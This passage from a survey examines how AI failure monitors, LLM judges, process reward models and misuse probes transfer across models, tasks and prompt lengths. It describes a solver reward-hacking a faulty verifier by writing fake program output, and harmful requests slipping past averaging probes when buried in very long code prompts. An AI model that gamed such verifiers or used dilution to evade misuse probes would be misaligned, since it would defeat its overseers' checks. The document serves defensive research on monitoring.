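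Advani concludes that the judges treat confident closing language as evidence of completion. On a scale from 0 to 1, three judges rated trajectories with such language 0.27 to 0.36 more complete than trajectories in which the agent admitted failure. Part of this gap is reasonable, because an admission of failure is good evidence of failure. Removing the final message is a better test of Advani's explanation. It raised Sonnet's AUROC from 0.576 to 0.640, as predicted, but lowered DeepSeek-R1's from 0.573 to 0.551, so confident endings are unlikely to be the whole cause of the judges' weak performance. Naagarajan and Streif saw the opposite bias in a Mistral judge, which called 99% of runs failures. All of Advani's judges date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may be able to exceed 0.65.

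The advantage of the word classifiers is also smaller than one of Advani's comparisons suggests. If staff review the 10% of runs with the highest scores, the classifier reportedly finds 72% of false successes and the best judge 13%. For any detector,

recall = precision × share flagged / base rate.

The reported precisions are 50% for the classifier and 58% for the judge. These imply base rates of about 7% and 45%, so the two figures evidently come from different test sets. When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect detector finds only 22% of them if it flags 10% of runs. The judge still did badly, because choosing runs at random would have given a precision of about 45%.

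### A monitor trained only on healthy runs

A classifier trained on failures learns the failures of one setting. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built a monitor that learns only from healthy runs and so needs no labelled failures. At each step it receives a numerical summary of the agent's text, the model's uncertainty about its tokens, and facts about the action, such as its type and whether it caused an error. A small network predicts the next step's values from the earlier ones. The monitor standardises the prediction error qₜ against healthy runs and keeps a running total,

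Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + z(qₜ) − κ),

where z(qₜ) is the standardised error and κ is an allowance for ordinary variation. Small errors drain away, while a run that keeps departing from the expected pattern builds up a high total. The monitor keeps separate totals for text, uncertainty and actions and uses the largest. It raises an alarm when this exceeds a threshold that only a chosen share of healthy runs, such as 5%, ever reach.

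Dubey fitted the monitor to agents built on Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on agents built on Llama-3.1-8B, with the same tasks, tools and plan for planting failures. On the Llama agents, its AUROC was 0.527 and it raised an alarm in 75% of healthy runs. Refitting it on healthy Llama runs raised the AUROC to 0.885. The Llama failures were therefore detectable, but the original monitor missed them because its baseline for normal behaviour didn't match the Llama agents.

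This looks like the reverse of Advani's result, in which changing the model family reduced performance only slightly. One likely reason is that a monitor trained only on one agent's healthy runs works much like a novelty detector, flagging any departure from that agent's usual behavior. A classifier trained on failures and successes from seven families could have learned to ignore differences in style that are unrelated to failure. Dubey's monitor can work without failure labels, but it needs a new collection of healthy runs for each agent. Naagarajan and Streif draw the same conclusion about their activation monitor.

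Planted failures may also be easier to detect than natural ones. Dubey collected 30 runs without planted failures, with the model set to choose more randomly. Eleven runs failed, and the existing monitors did worse than chance at distinguishing them from the successful runs, with AUROCs of 0.31 to 0.42. Even with a reference set of healthy runs collected at the same setting, 36% of healthy runs set off an alarm. Eleven failures are too few for a precise estimate, but the result gives no evidence that success on planted failures would carry over to natural ones.

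### Good ranking with almost no detections

Dubey also tested the monitor on AFTraj-2K, a collection of trajectories from another project, with 1,111 healthy and 771 failed runs. The monitor largely kept its ability to rank failed runs above healthy ones, with an AUROC of 0.745, which is respectable for unfamiliar agents and frameworks. But at an alarm budget of 5%, it caught only 4.8% of the failures, which made it useless as an alarm.

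AUROC can hide this because it averages recall r over every possible false-positive rate φ:

AUROC = ∫₀¹ r(φ) dφ.

An operator who can tolerate 5% false alarms uses only the far left of that curve. If the monitor's actual false-alarm rate was near the allowed limit, it flagged failing runs no more often than healthy ones, and it distinguished them only at looser thresholds. Unlike in the hotel-booking example, changing the threshold would not solve the problem, because lowering it would catch more failures only by allowing many more false alarms.

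Much of the problem is that most failures are too short for the monitor to detect. Its running total needs several abnormal steps to build up, but 61% of the failed runs in AFTraj-2K ended within three steps of the first error, and the monitor detected none of these. It caught 51% of the runs that continued for at least nine steps after the first error, but those made up only 7% of failed runs.

On ATBench, a second outside collection, the monitor's AUROC was 0.779, nearly the same as on the first, but its detection rate was 31.1%, more than six times as high. An operator who looked only at AUROC would have expected the monitor to perform about equally well on both. Detection again varied by type of failure. The monitor caught 51% of cases in which the agent acted with more privileges than it needed, and 4% of cases in which the agent gave inaccurate information.

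### Checking totals and tool calls directly

Detecting some agent errors does not require a learned score. Dubey wrote a few deterministic checks, fixed rules that always give the same verdict on the same trajectory. One recomputes the total in the agent's answer from the results its tools returned. Another tests whether the agent made every tool call the task requires, and a third tests whether each tool result has a form that the tool can produce.

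On one set of runs, the check on totals caught 60% of failures, and adding the check on required calls raised this to 96%. Neither check flagged any of the 63 healthy runs. The learned monitor caught 54% of the same failures and flagged 11 (17%) of the healthy runs. Dubey designed the checks after looking at failures from this set, so a later test on 120 new runs, with the rules unchanged, is better evidence. In that test, the two checks caught 93% of failures and again flagged none of the 64 healthy runs. With no false alarms in 127 healthy runs across both sets, the true false alarm rate could still be about 2%, which is far below the learned monitor's 17%.

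The same checks worked on Llama agents without adjustment, catching all 110 failures and flagging none of the 10 healthy runs. They carry over between models because none of their rules depends on what a typical Qwen run looks like. For example, a total that does not match the tool results is wrong whichever model wrote it.

The checks depend on the task. A developer has to know which calls a task requires and which figures should add up, and someone who moves the agent from shopping totals to travel advice has to write new rules. The checks also assume that the tools return correct data, so a wrong but plausible price from a faulty database passes. The check on the form of tool results caught 46% of the planted cases of corrupted content and 44% of those in which the agent was stuck in a loop, but none of the other kinds of planted failure.

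Learned monitors and judges can cover some of these gaps. In the same study, a Gemini 2.5 Flash judge caught all 21 cases in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of the cases of corrupted content. The learned monitor caught all the corrupted-content cases in that set of runs. For the airline, a rule that looks up every refund the assistant announces would be a sensible first layer. It would catch errors like the $686 case in any domain with a payment record, but catching a misquoted fare condition would require a different rule or a judge.

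### Loops, errors and the length of a run

General features of behaviour, such as how often an agent repeats an action, fall between vocabulary and hand-written rules. In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) used 31 such features to estimate after each step whether a web agent would fail. They added 18 features that measure how consistently the agent chooses its next action when asked several times. A logistic regression combined the features into a risk score.

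In one example, an agent has to set a due date in January 2030. It clicks "Previous Month" twice instead of opening the list of years, accidentally closes the calendar, and then cycles among the same three page elements for fourteen steps. Repeated clicks like these would be a bad sign in a project-planning tool or on a travel site, even though the words on the page would be different.

Pan and colleagues tested this by training a monitor on four categories of website and testing it on a fifth. They reduced the training data to the amount available for the fifth category, so that a larger dataset would not give this monitor an advantage. On average, its AUROC differed by 0.0005 from that of a monitor trained on the fifth category. A method that uses the model's token probabilities did better than the behavioural monitor on shopping sites but worse on the other four categories.

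This is much better transfer than Advani found between airline and retail, but the change was also smaller, because web agents click, type and scroll on every site, while the airline and retail agents had different tools. Pan and colleagues also used the same agent framework throughout and did not test a word classifier on the same split, so the choice of features may explain only part of the difference. The monitor detected failures only moderately well to begin with. At a threshold that would wrongly stop 20% of successful runs, it caught about 44% of failures before the run ended.

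Even a feature unrelated to vocabulary can predict failure in one domain but not in another. Naagarajan and Streif used transcript length as a detector and found an AUROC of 0.740 for airline tasks but 0.456 for retail tasks. Failing airline agents worked longer before they gave up, while failing retail runs were slightly shorter than successful ones. A rule learned from airline tasks that long runs tend to fail would therefore do slightly worse than guessing on retail tasks.

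They found a similar shortcut in tests where a monitor must identify the step at which a run went wrong. Always choosing the last step was correct for 96% of one Llama model's retail failures, because in most of them the agent had quit and the labels marked the step where it quit. The same rule was correct for only 15% of the airline failures of a Qwen agent, which more often took a harmful action partway through.

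### One agent's action patterns applied to another

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, reduced each trajectory to a sequence of action types, such as "look up reservation" or "reply to user". They then built an automaton, a map with one state for each type and an arrow for each pair that occurs in succession. If C(q, a) counts how often action a followed state q in training, the estimated probability of a is

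P(a | q) = (C(q, a) + 1) / (Σ C(q, a′) + |A|),

where the sum runs over all actions a′ and |A| is the number of action types. A run full of improbable steps is surprising. A classifier uses this surprise, together with features such as the error rate in each state, to predict whether the run failed.

The researchers trained the classifier on one of four models and tested it on the same model and on each of the others. The results are mean AUROCs:

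| Domain | Same model | Different model | Range over pairs of different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.926 | 0.773 | 0.56–0.92 |
| Retail | 0.749 | 0.681 | 0.54–0.79 |
| Telecom | 0.956 | 0.905 | 0.82–0.99 |
| Average | 0.877 | 0.786 | – |

The average loss of 0.09 is moderate, but some pairs of models lost almost nothing while others fell nearly to the level of random guessing. That range matters to an operator who has only one pair.

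The four models use nearly the same set of moves. An automaton built from one model's runs could replay between 96% and 99% of another's steps on average. But whether a run fits the automaton predicts failure only about as well as chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50. On these customer-service tasks, failing agents mostly make the same moves as successful ones but in different proportions, which partly depend on the model.

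Advani's decision trees lost less on a new model family, falling from 0.940 to 0.913. They were trained on data from seven families, whereas each of Cho and colleagues' classifiers was trained on data from one model, so variety in the training data may have helped. The comparison is loose because Cho and colleagues predicted failures of every kind and used different features. In both studies, the models attempted the same tasks, so the new model's runs may have resembled the training data more than they would in a new deployment.

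### Robot policies and altered camera images

A robot policy is a model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Its monitor should raise an alarm before a failure, such as the robot dropping something. In *REAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) built a monitor with two parts. One estimates from the current image how likely the run is to fail. The other predicts how the robot's next planned movements will change a compact numerical representation of the image, and estimates the risk of failure from that prediction. Either part can raise the alarm.

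They tested this design with four combinations of policy and simulated benchmark, and its balanced accuracy was between 0.77 and 0.87. On a real robot, it was 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.90 for stacking plates and 0.80 for picking up cubes. For each real task, the researchers collected new successful and failed runs to train the monitor and set its threshold. The results therefore show that the design works in several settings, but they don't show that a monitor trained in one setting works in another.

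Some rival designs were less consistent even when fitted to each setting. FIPER, which looks for unusual images and uncertain movements, had a balanced accuracy of 0.87 with one policy and 0.60 with another. A version of SAFE, which reads the policy's activations, ranged from 0.53 to 0.87. A monitoring method that did well on one robot policy may therefore do poorly on another, even after retraining.

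In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) tested a monitor on a new visual disturbance without retraining it, but did not test it on new tasks. Covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle reduced the success rate of OpenVLA, an open robot policy with 7 billion parameters, from 57% to 17% on five simulated tasks. They trained a linear probe on these runs to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. Its AUROC was 0.972 with the rectangle and 0.689 when they instead shifted the image horizontally or vertically.

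Even the higher figure may partly reflect cues other than failure itself. The runs used for fitting and testing began from the same positions, and the test compared only steps within failed runs. When a run failed without a specific error, such as a dropped object, the researchers set the moment of failure at the time limit. A probe that tracked how far the run had progressed could then rank the last steps highest without detecting any error. It might also respond to image degradation, which is common to both disturbances.

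According to Mahato and Ren, SAFE's developers tested it on unseen tasks. But even if a detector's ranking of steps carries over to new tasks, it still needs a workable threshold. Mahato and Ren set the threshold for their own probe so that 5% of steps in runs with unaltered images scored above it, and the probe started an average of 3.32 warnings per run. A low rate per step adds up over a long run, and an operator has to respond to each warning. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since OpenVLA also failed in 43 of 100 runs with unaltered images. But a robot that stopped three times in a typical run would be hard to use, even if the probe ranked its steps well.

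## Checkers of reasoning steps on harder problems and other solvers

A written solution to a mathematics problem is also a sequence of steps, and an expert can often say exactly which one is wrong. A process reward model is trained to judge each step. Developers use it to choose among several solutions, steer the solver (the monitored model) while it works, or reward good steps in training. The solver may face harder problems than those in the process reward model's training data, or be replaced by another model.

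*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a solver has to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 with cos n° = cos 568°, which is 152. The solver correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then uses the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign. The checker should flag this step but does not have to judge the later ones, because a step that follows validly from a false one is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

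### Two ways to label a step

The most reliable way to label steps is to have people read them. PRM800K, a widely used dataset, has about 800,000 human labels on solutions to problems from MATH, a collection at school and university level. Such labels are expensive, so many developers estimate them instead. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. A language model called the completer continues the solution N times from a given step. If M continuations reach the known answer, M/N estimates the chance of success from that step. Many datasets count the step as correct if even one continuation succeeds.

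This label records whether the solution can still reach the correct answer, not whether the step itself is right. A strong model that completes the solution may repair a mistake, so the wrong step is labeled correct. A weak model may fail even after a correct step. Sun and colleagues reduce the first problem by comparing the chance of success after the step with the chance when starting from the question alone. They label the step wrong if it cuts the chance of success by at least half.

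The two kinds of label differ most on hard problems. Zheng and colleagues had experts check solutions whose final answers were correct. The experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of these solutions on GSM8K, the set of school problems, and 18.8% on MATH. On two sets of competition problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, they found one in 32.2% and 51.8%. A checker that learned to predict correct final answers would therefore detect errors fairly well on GSM8K but poorly on Omni-MATH.

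### The drop on ProcessBench

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions to problems from these four sets, written by 12 models. A checker has to identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. The benchmark's F1 is the harmonic mean of the checker's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on error-free ones, so unlike the F1 used for vulnerability detectors, it does not depend on the base rate.

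Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning*, listed an F1 of 70.8 on GSM8K and 21.0 on Omni-MATH for Skywork-PRM-7B, an open process reward model. The drop may not be entirely a failure to transfer, because harder problems are also harder to check, even for a detector trained on them. In ProcessBench, the first three experts agreed on 66.7% of the flawed GSM8K solutions but only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions. The flawed Omni-MATH solutions also had more steps in which to look for the error, averaging 8.6 compared with 5.3 for GSM8K.

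General models prompted to check the same solutions give a rough idea of how much problem difficulty affects scores. GPT-4o fell from 79.2 to 53.5, QwQ-32B-Preview from 88.0 to 61.3 and Llama-3.3-70B from 82.9 to 43.0. These losses of 26 to 40 points are large, but smaller than the 50 points Skywork-PRM-7B lost.

Skywork-PRM-7B rejects more sound solutions on harder problems, and the greater length of those solutions explains only a small part of the increase. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the checker passed 82.9% of the sound GSM8K solutions, which average 5.1 steps, and 41.9% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions, which average 7.4. If the chance of a false alarm at each step had stayed the same, it would have passed about 0.829^(7.4/5.1), or 76%, of the sound Omni-MATH solutions.

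### Poor labels or poor transfer?

A team at Qwen, the group behind the models of that name, isolated the effect of the labels. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, labelled the same 860,000 solutions in two ways, once with sampled continuations and once with a prompted judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. They trained a checker on each version and a third on 264,000 examples from PRM800K. These are the F1 scores:

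| Training labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Drop, first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 54.2 |
| Prompted judge, same solutions | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 24.8 |
| Human (MATH problems only) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 23.9 |

The first two checkers were trained on the same problems and solutions, so the difference between them comes from the labels. Continuation labels gave the best score on the easiest problems and the worst on the hardest. The other two checkers dropped by about as much as Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which Zhu and colleagues report fell from 76.2 to 52.2 as a prompted checker. Harder problems alone could explain a drop of that size. Poor labels therefore probably explain most of the first checker's apparent poor transfer.

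The checker trained on continuations wrongly flagged 9% of sound GSM8K solutions and 46% of sound Omni-MATH ones. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues point out that continuation labels teach a model to predict success. On a hard problem, success is unlikely even after a correct step, so a model trained this way would tend to raise false alarms. Training on such labels can also produce a checker that misses errors. One trained on Math-Shepherd, an older dataset labelled with continuations, passed 95% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions but located only 4% of the errors in the flawed ones.

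The problem would not have shown up in a common test where each checker chooses the best of eight solutions and only the final answer counts. The checker trained on the team's continuation labels did best of the checkers on this test, averaging 65.9% over seven benchmarks, while the one trained on human labels averaged 64.9%. Neither beat taking the most common answer, which scored 66.2%.

To fix this, the team kept only the solutions where the continuations and the judge agreed on the first wrong step. This left about 40% of the data, and a checker trained on it did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. Continuation labels have remained weak in later work. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) reports F1 scores for them of 35.2 on GSM8K and 18.9 on Omni-MATH.

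Zhu and colleagues tried to reduce the shift by showing the checker similar questions and steps, retrieved from a database, before it judged a new step. Average F1 rose from 59.9 to 65.8. The gain was 9.0 points on the easier GSM8K problems and 6.4 on the harder Omni-MATH problems, so retrieval did not narrow the gap between them.

By late 2026, some trained checkers no longer scored lower on harder problems. GPRM-14B, the larger model of Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, scores 74.7 on GSM8K and 75.3 on the harder Omni-MATH, and GenPRM-7B scores 73.7 and 73.8. Both write an analysis of each step before judging it. GPRM also reads the steps that follow, and withholding these from a smaller version lowered its average F1 from 72.3 to 56.3. The scores are even partly because the checkers are weak on easy problems. GPRM-14B locates 62.3% of the errors in GSM8K solutions, compared with 72.5% in Omni-MATH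 solutions. OpenAI's o1-mini, prompted without such training, still does better on both sets, at 93.2 and 82.4.

Evidence on transfer from mathematics to agents is mixed. Without training on agents, GPRM-14B found the earliest wrong step in 54.0% of a set of failed agent runs, compared with 45.0% for the best method based on GPT-4.1. But *ToolPRMBench* (2026) found that many checkers trained on mathematics or web navigation struggled to exceed 55% accuracy when judging steps in which an agent uses software tools.

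### From mathematics to code, and from one solver to another

Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained a detector that scores every token, so nobody has to divide a solution into steps. Its training data were mathematics solutions by GPT-4o-mini, in which four other models had marked the errors. The researchers then tried it on program code and on solutions by other models. The scores below are F1 over tokens in flawed solutions, with marks by stronger models, including GPT-5, as the standard:

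| Detector | Maths by GPT-4o-mini | Code-Elo, code by GPT-4o-mini | LiveCodeBench, code by GPT-4o-mini | Maths by Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on maths by GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 49.4 | 41.3 | 41.4 |
| Trained on mixed data | 64.6 | 73.6 | 70.2 | 42.5 |
| Separate detectors, weights averaged | 48.8 | 68.0 | 63.5 | 33.4 |

The mixed data added code by both solvers and mathematics solutions by Gemini. This raised the scores on code by 24 and 29 points, so the original detector's main problem there was a lack of training on code. The score on Gemini's mathematics rose by only 1 point, so unfamiliar style is unlikely to be the main reason it was low. Gemini's errors may be harder to find, or the models that marked the training data may have missed many of them. The original detector also worked well on two other solvers, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B, which suggests that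 a change of solver is not always a serious problem.

Averaging the weights of separately trained detectors avoids retraining on all the data whenever a new domain is added. This kept most of the improvement on code but made the detector worse on mathematics. On sound solutions by Gemini, the averaged detector wrongly flagged about 39% of the tokens, compared with 3% for the detector trained on mixed data.

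### A generative verifier across logical styles

Another kind of checker judges translations into formal logic. A language model translates a problem from English into formulas, and the program Z3 determines whether they can all be true together. If the model writes "less than" instead of "greater than", Z3 may return the same verdict as it would for a correct translation. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, trained verifiers to find such errors. To label each translation, they used Z3 to test whether it and a reference translation implied each other.

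Their generative verifier answers "Yes" or "No" to the question of whether a translation is faithful, and its score is

P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

They compared it with two reward models that output a single number through an added layer. One judges steps and the other outcomes, and both use the same 27-billion-parameter base model. One version of the generative verifier also trained on 732 "mined" errors. These were small edits to correct translations, kept only if Z3 showed that they changed the meaning but not the verdict. Averaging the published AUROCs over six datasets in other logical styles gives:

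| Verifier | Original style | Mean of six other styles | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative, with mined errors | 0.961 | 0.853 | 0.642–0.964 |
| Generative, without mined errors | 0.956 | 0.745 | 0.593–0.831 |
| Process reward model | 0.756 | 0.687 | 0.559–0.797 |
| Outcome reward model | 0.762 | 0.541 | 0.509–0.577 |

The generative verifier with mined errors did best on every style and kept an AUROC above 0.9 on three of them. Singh and colleagues conclude that the generative format generalises better, but the table only partly supports this. The process reward model scored much lower on the original, but its score dropped less on average and was slightly higher on three of the six styles than on the original. Without mined errors, the generative verifier's score dropped about as much as the outcome reward model's.

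Training on the mined errors raised AUROC by 0.005 in the original style, where the test errors were a translator's real mistakes. It raised AUROC by 0.11 on average in the other styles, where the test errors, like the mined ones, were small edits to correct translations. Much of the robustness may therefore come from training on the same kind of error that appears in the test. The detector might be less robust for an operator whose translator makes several related mistakes at once.

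### When the solver learns from the checker

In all these tests, the checker had no influence on the solver's solutions. Once a developer uses the checker to select or reward solutions, most of the remaining errors are ones the checker misses.

Suppose a solver produces 50 wrong solutions. Forty contain type A errors, of which the checker catches 95%, and ten contain type B errors, of which it catches 20%. It catches 38 + 2 = 40, so recall is 80%. Of the ten that pass, two are type A and eight are type B. In general, if wᵢ is the share of type i among the wrong solutions and rᵢ is the checker's recall on it, its share among those that pass is

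wᵢ(1 − rᵢ) / Σⱼ wⱼ(1 − rⱼ).

If the developer now trains the solver on the solutions that passed, and the solver's new errors follow the same proportions as the errors in those solutions, 20% will be type A and 80% type B. Recall falls to 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 20% = 35%, although the checker is no worse on either type. A second round would lower it to about 21%. A test on the original 50 solutions would still show 80% recall.

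The user may still be better off, as with the robot arm whose remaining failures were harder to see. Before training, the solver made 50 errors and the checker missed ten of them. Now that the checker catches 35% of errors, it will miss fewer than ten only if the solver makes 15 or fewer on the same problems.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) observed a much faster decline. They trained small models on sums of decimal numbers, using rewards from a deliberately faulty verifier. One version of the verifier accepted any answer within a certain relative error of the correct one. By about step 50 of training, it accepted nearly all wrong answers, so its recall had fallen almost to zero and the solver stopped improving. Another version accepted any answer containing the word "python". The solver learned to write something like a program and invent its output,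 and its accuracy collapsed. Random mistakes by the verifier only slowed training, since a solver cannot learn to provoke them.

The verifier's initial error rate did not predict how much it harmed the solver. When the researchers narrowed the first fault so that the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, the verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but the solver ended up worse. Using a perfect verifier at every tenth step largely prevented the stalling, but in the "python" case the solver still collapsed unless the perfect verifier was used at every second step. These faults were deliberately simple, and a learned checker may have weaknesses that are harder for a solver to find.

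### Training a checker on the errors it provokes

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, March 2026), a theoretical paper, analyses a related feedback loop. A solver proposes one step at a time, moving on if the checker accepts the step and trying again if it doesn't. After too many rejections, the system answers "I don't know". Without a checker, a solver that gets each step right half the time completes a ten-step solution correctly about 0.1% of the time. With a perfect checker and up to ten independent attempts per step, this rises to about 99%.

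The paper distinguishes soundness errors, in which the checker accepts a wrong step, from completeness errors, in which it rejects a correct one. Completeness errors can lead a solver to change its approach and make errors it would otherwise have avoided, so they may be more harmful than they seem, even though the solver can try again.

In one of the theorems, Balcan and colleagues construct a solver that often proposes a particular wrong step after a correct step is rejected, but almost never otherwise. A perfect checker never rejects a correct step, so training data from sessions with one contain almost no examples of that wrong step. A learned checker will sometimes reject a correct step, and then it has to judge an error it was not trained on.

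Let m be the number of training sessions and d the VC dimension of the possible checkers, a measure of their complexity. A checker trained on sessions run with a perfect checker must either reject correct steps at a rate that does not shrink with more data, or accept wrong steps at a rate of at least order d/m. A checker trained on sessions shaped by its own decisions, with correct labels added, can reduce the rate of accepted errors to roughly 1/m. With d = 100 and m = 10,000, and ignoring constants and logarithms, these rates of accepted errors are 1% and 0.01%.

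The theorem shows that such a solver can exist, but real solvers may respond less badly to feedback. The theorem's solver also stays fixed and only responds to feedback, while the one in the worked example learns. In both cases, data collected before the checker was in use contain too few of the errors it will later miss. In the worked example, labelling new solutions from the retrained solver would reveal the 35% recall and supply many more type B errors to train on.

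Balcan and colleagues show that a program can produce such labels without an expert each time if every training problem has only a few correct solutions and all of them are known. The program labels each proposed step by checking whether the solution so far matches the beginning of a known one. This method would suit some puzzles better than open-ended proofs, which can have many valid solutions.

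## Google's misuse probes when prompts became much longer

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to flag requests for help with cyberattacks as they arrive at Gemini, Google's main language model. Their paper, published in January 2026, is the fullest public account of preparing probes for production. The probes detect harmful requests instead of wrong answers, so the label z is 1 if the request is malicious, whatever Gemini replies. The transfer problem is the same, because a probe trained on one set of labelled examples has to work on traffic that looks different.

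Cybersecurity is a hard subject for such a probe because a student who asks how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 uses much the same vocabulary as someone planning an attack. The probes' training data included 1,928 short attack requests but no long prompts. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough for a user to paste in several codebases.

To test the probes at that length, the researchers had Gemini recall public code repositories related to a request and put this code around it. The ordinary prompts made this way averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Each harmful prompt had a short malicious request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository, and the rest was a very large amount of harmless code.

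### Four ways to combine token scores

A probe computes a score for every token and has to combine these into one score for the prompt, a step called pooling. Let vⱼ be the score of token j, and let aⱼ be a second learned number that sets how much attention the token gets. The main designs are:

- mean pooling, s = (1/n) Σⱼ vⱼ;
- attention pooling, s = Σⱼ exp(aⱼ) vⱼ / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ);
- hard maximum, s = maxⱼ vⱼ;
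- maximum of rolling means, s = maxₜ [ Σⱼ exp(aⱼ) vⱼ / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ) ], where the sums cover only the ten tokens ending at t.

All but the mean probe usually have ten or more "heads", each with its own learned weights, and add up the results.

Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that each score 3, every other token in the prompt scores −1, and the probe raises an alarm when the prompt scores above 0. Mean pooling gives a prompt of n tokens a score of −1 + 200/n, which is 1 for 100 tokens and −0.9998 for 900,000. Lowering the threshold would not help, because the request raises the longer prompt's average by only about 0.0002, and the averages of ordinary prompts differ by much more than that.

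With attention pooling, the same problem appears only in longer prompts. If aⱼ is 6 higher for the harmful tokens, each counts as much as exp(6) ≈ 403 ordinary tokens. The harmful tokens then receive 95% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt, which scores 2.8, but only 2% in a 900,000-token prompt, which scores −0.91. About 60,000 ordinary tokens bring the score down to zero, compared with 150 under mean pooling.

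Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that with this kind of weighting, no token's weight can exceed exp(δ)/n if the attention scores differ by at most δ. This limit shrinks towards zero as n grows. In the attention heads of two small Gemma models reading a file of code, δ averaged between 5 and 6, so the 6 in the example is plausible, though a probe's own scores may spread more widely. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failures to find documents in very large collections to the same effect. One remedy it studies is to multiply the attention scores by the logarithm of the collection's size, so that the relevant text's lead grows with the amount of text around it.

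A hard maximum scores the example at 3 whatever its length. The cost is false alarms. If each ordinary token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, and tokens are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ,

or 0.1% for 1,000 tokens and 59% for 900,000. Neighbouring tokens are not really independent, but more tokens still mean more chances for one of them to score high by accident.

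Taking rolling means of the token scores reduces this risk, because a stray token has to outweigh its neighbours. With equal weights, one token scoring 8 among nine scoring −1 gives a window average of −0.1 and no alarm, while a window inside the harmful request still averages 3. Some risk remains because Google's version weights the tokens in a window by attention, so a stray token with a large weight can dominate the average, and a longer prompt still has more windows from which to take the maximum.

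Anthropic's probe smooths its scores for the same reason. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, it averages over 16 tokens in training, because otherwise a single token could wrongly flag a whole conversation. In use it keeps a running average,

Eₜ = αvₜ + (1 − α)Eₜ₋₁,

which requires storing only one number between tokens. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, had earlier proposed taking the maximum of such an average, and Kramár and colleagues tested their version with α = 0.5. At that setting the newest token supplies half of the average, so the stray token scoring 8 would lift it from −1 to 3.5 and set off an alarm.

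### Results on long prompts

The measured error rates follow the pattern of the example:

| Detector | Harmful long prompts missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, maximum of running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Hard maximum, default heads | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Hard maximum, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% |
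| Maximum of rolling means (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| AlphaEvolve design | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The mean and attention probes had missed only 13.7% and 10.0% of the short attacks, so they failed on the long ones because of length, not subject. Kramár and colleagues write that they introduced the hard maximum because attention pooling raised too many alarms on long prompts, but in their results the attention probe flagged none of the 812 ordinary long prompts and missed most of the harmful ones.

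The selected probe's 3.0% miss rate on long prompts would be only 7 misses if the test set had 231 harmful long prompts, a size that fits all but one of the published miss rates for long prompts. The true rate could then be anywhere from about 1.5% to 6%, still far below that of either averaging probe.

Much of the hard maximum's trouble with long prompts came from its threshold, which was chosen on short prompts and was much too low for long ones. With settings that penalised false alarms more heavily, the version with 20 heads flagged 23% of ordinary long prompts instead of 82%, and it missed 0.9% of the harmful ones instead of none. It evidently still ranked many harmful prompts above ordinary ones. The mean probe missed nearly every harmful long prompt under the original settings and every one under the stricter settings.

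AlphaEvolve is a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, it tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at one that takes a maximum, without being told to use one. But its feedback included the probes' errors on some long prompts, so its result is weaker evidence that a design developed only on short prompts can carry over to long ones.

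Training on long prompts also worked, producing the probe with the lowest overall error in the main comparison. It cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens do not fit in the processors' memory and have to be moved in and out. A company that trains hundreds of probes to compare designs therefore has good reason to look for better pooling, though one that needs a single final probe might find the expense worthwhile.

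Taking the maximum does not work best for every task. McKenzie and colleagues introduced the rolling-means probe, but they detected high-stakes conversations better with attention, softmax and mean pooling. Whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on the whole conversation, while a request for an attack may take up only one line. Kramár and colleagues also found that attention pooling did slightly better than rolling means on public classification tasks where the training and test data came from the same source.

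### The same dilution in guard models

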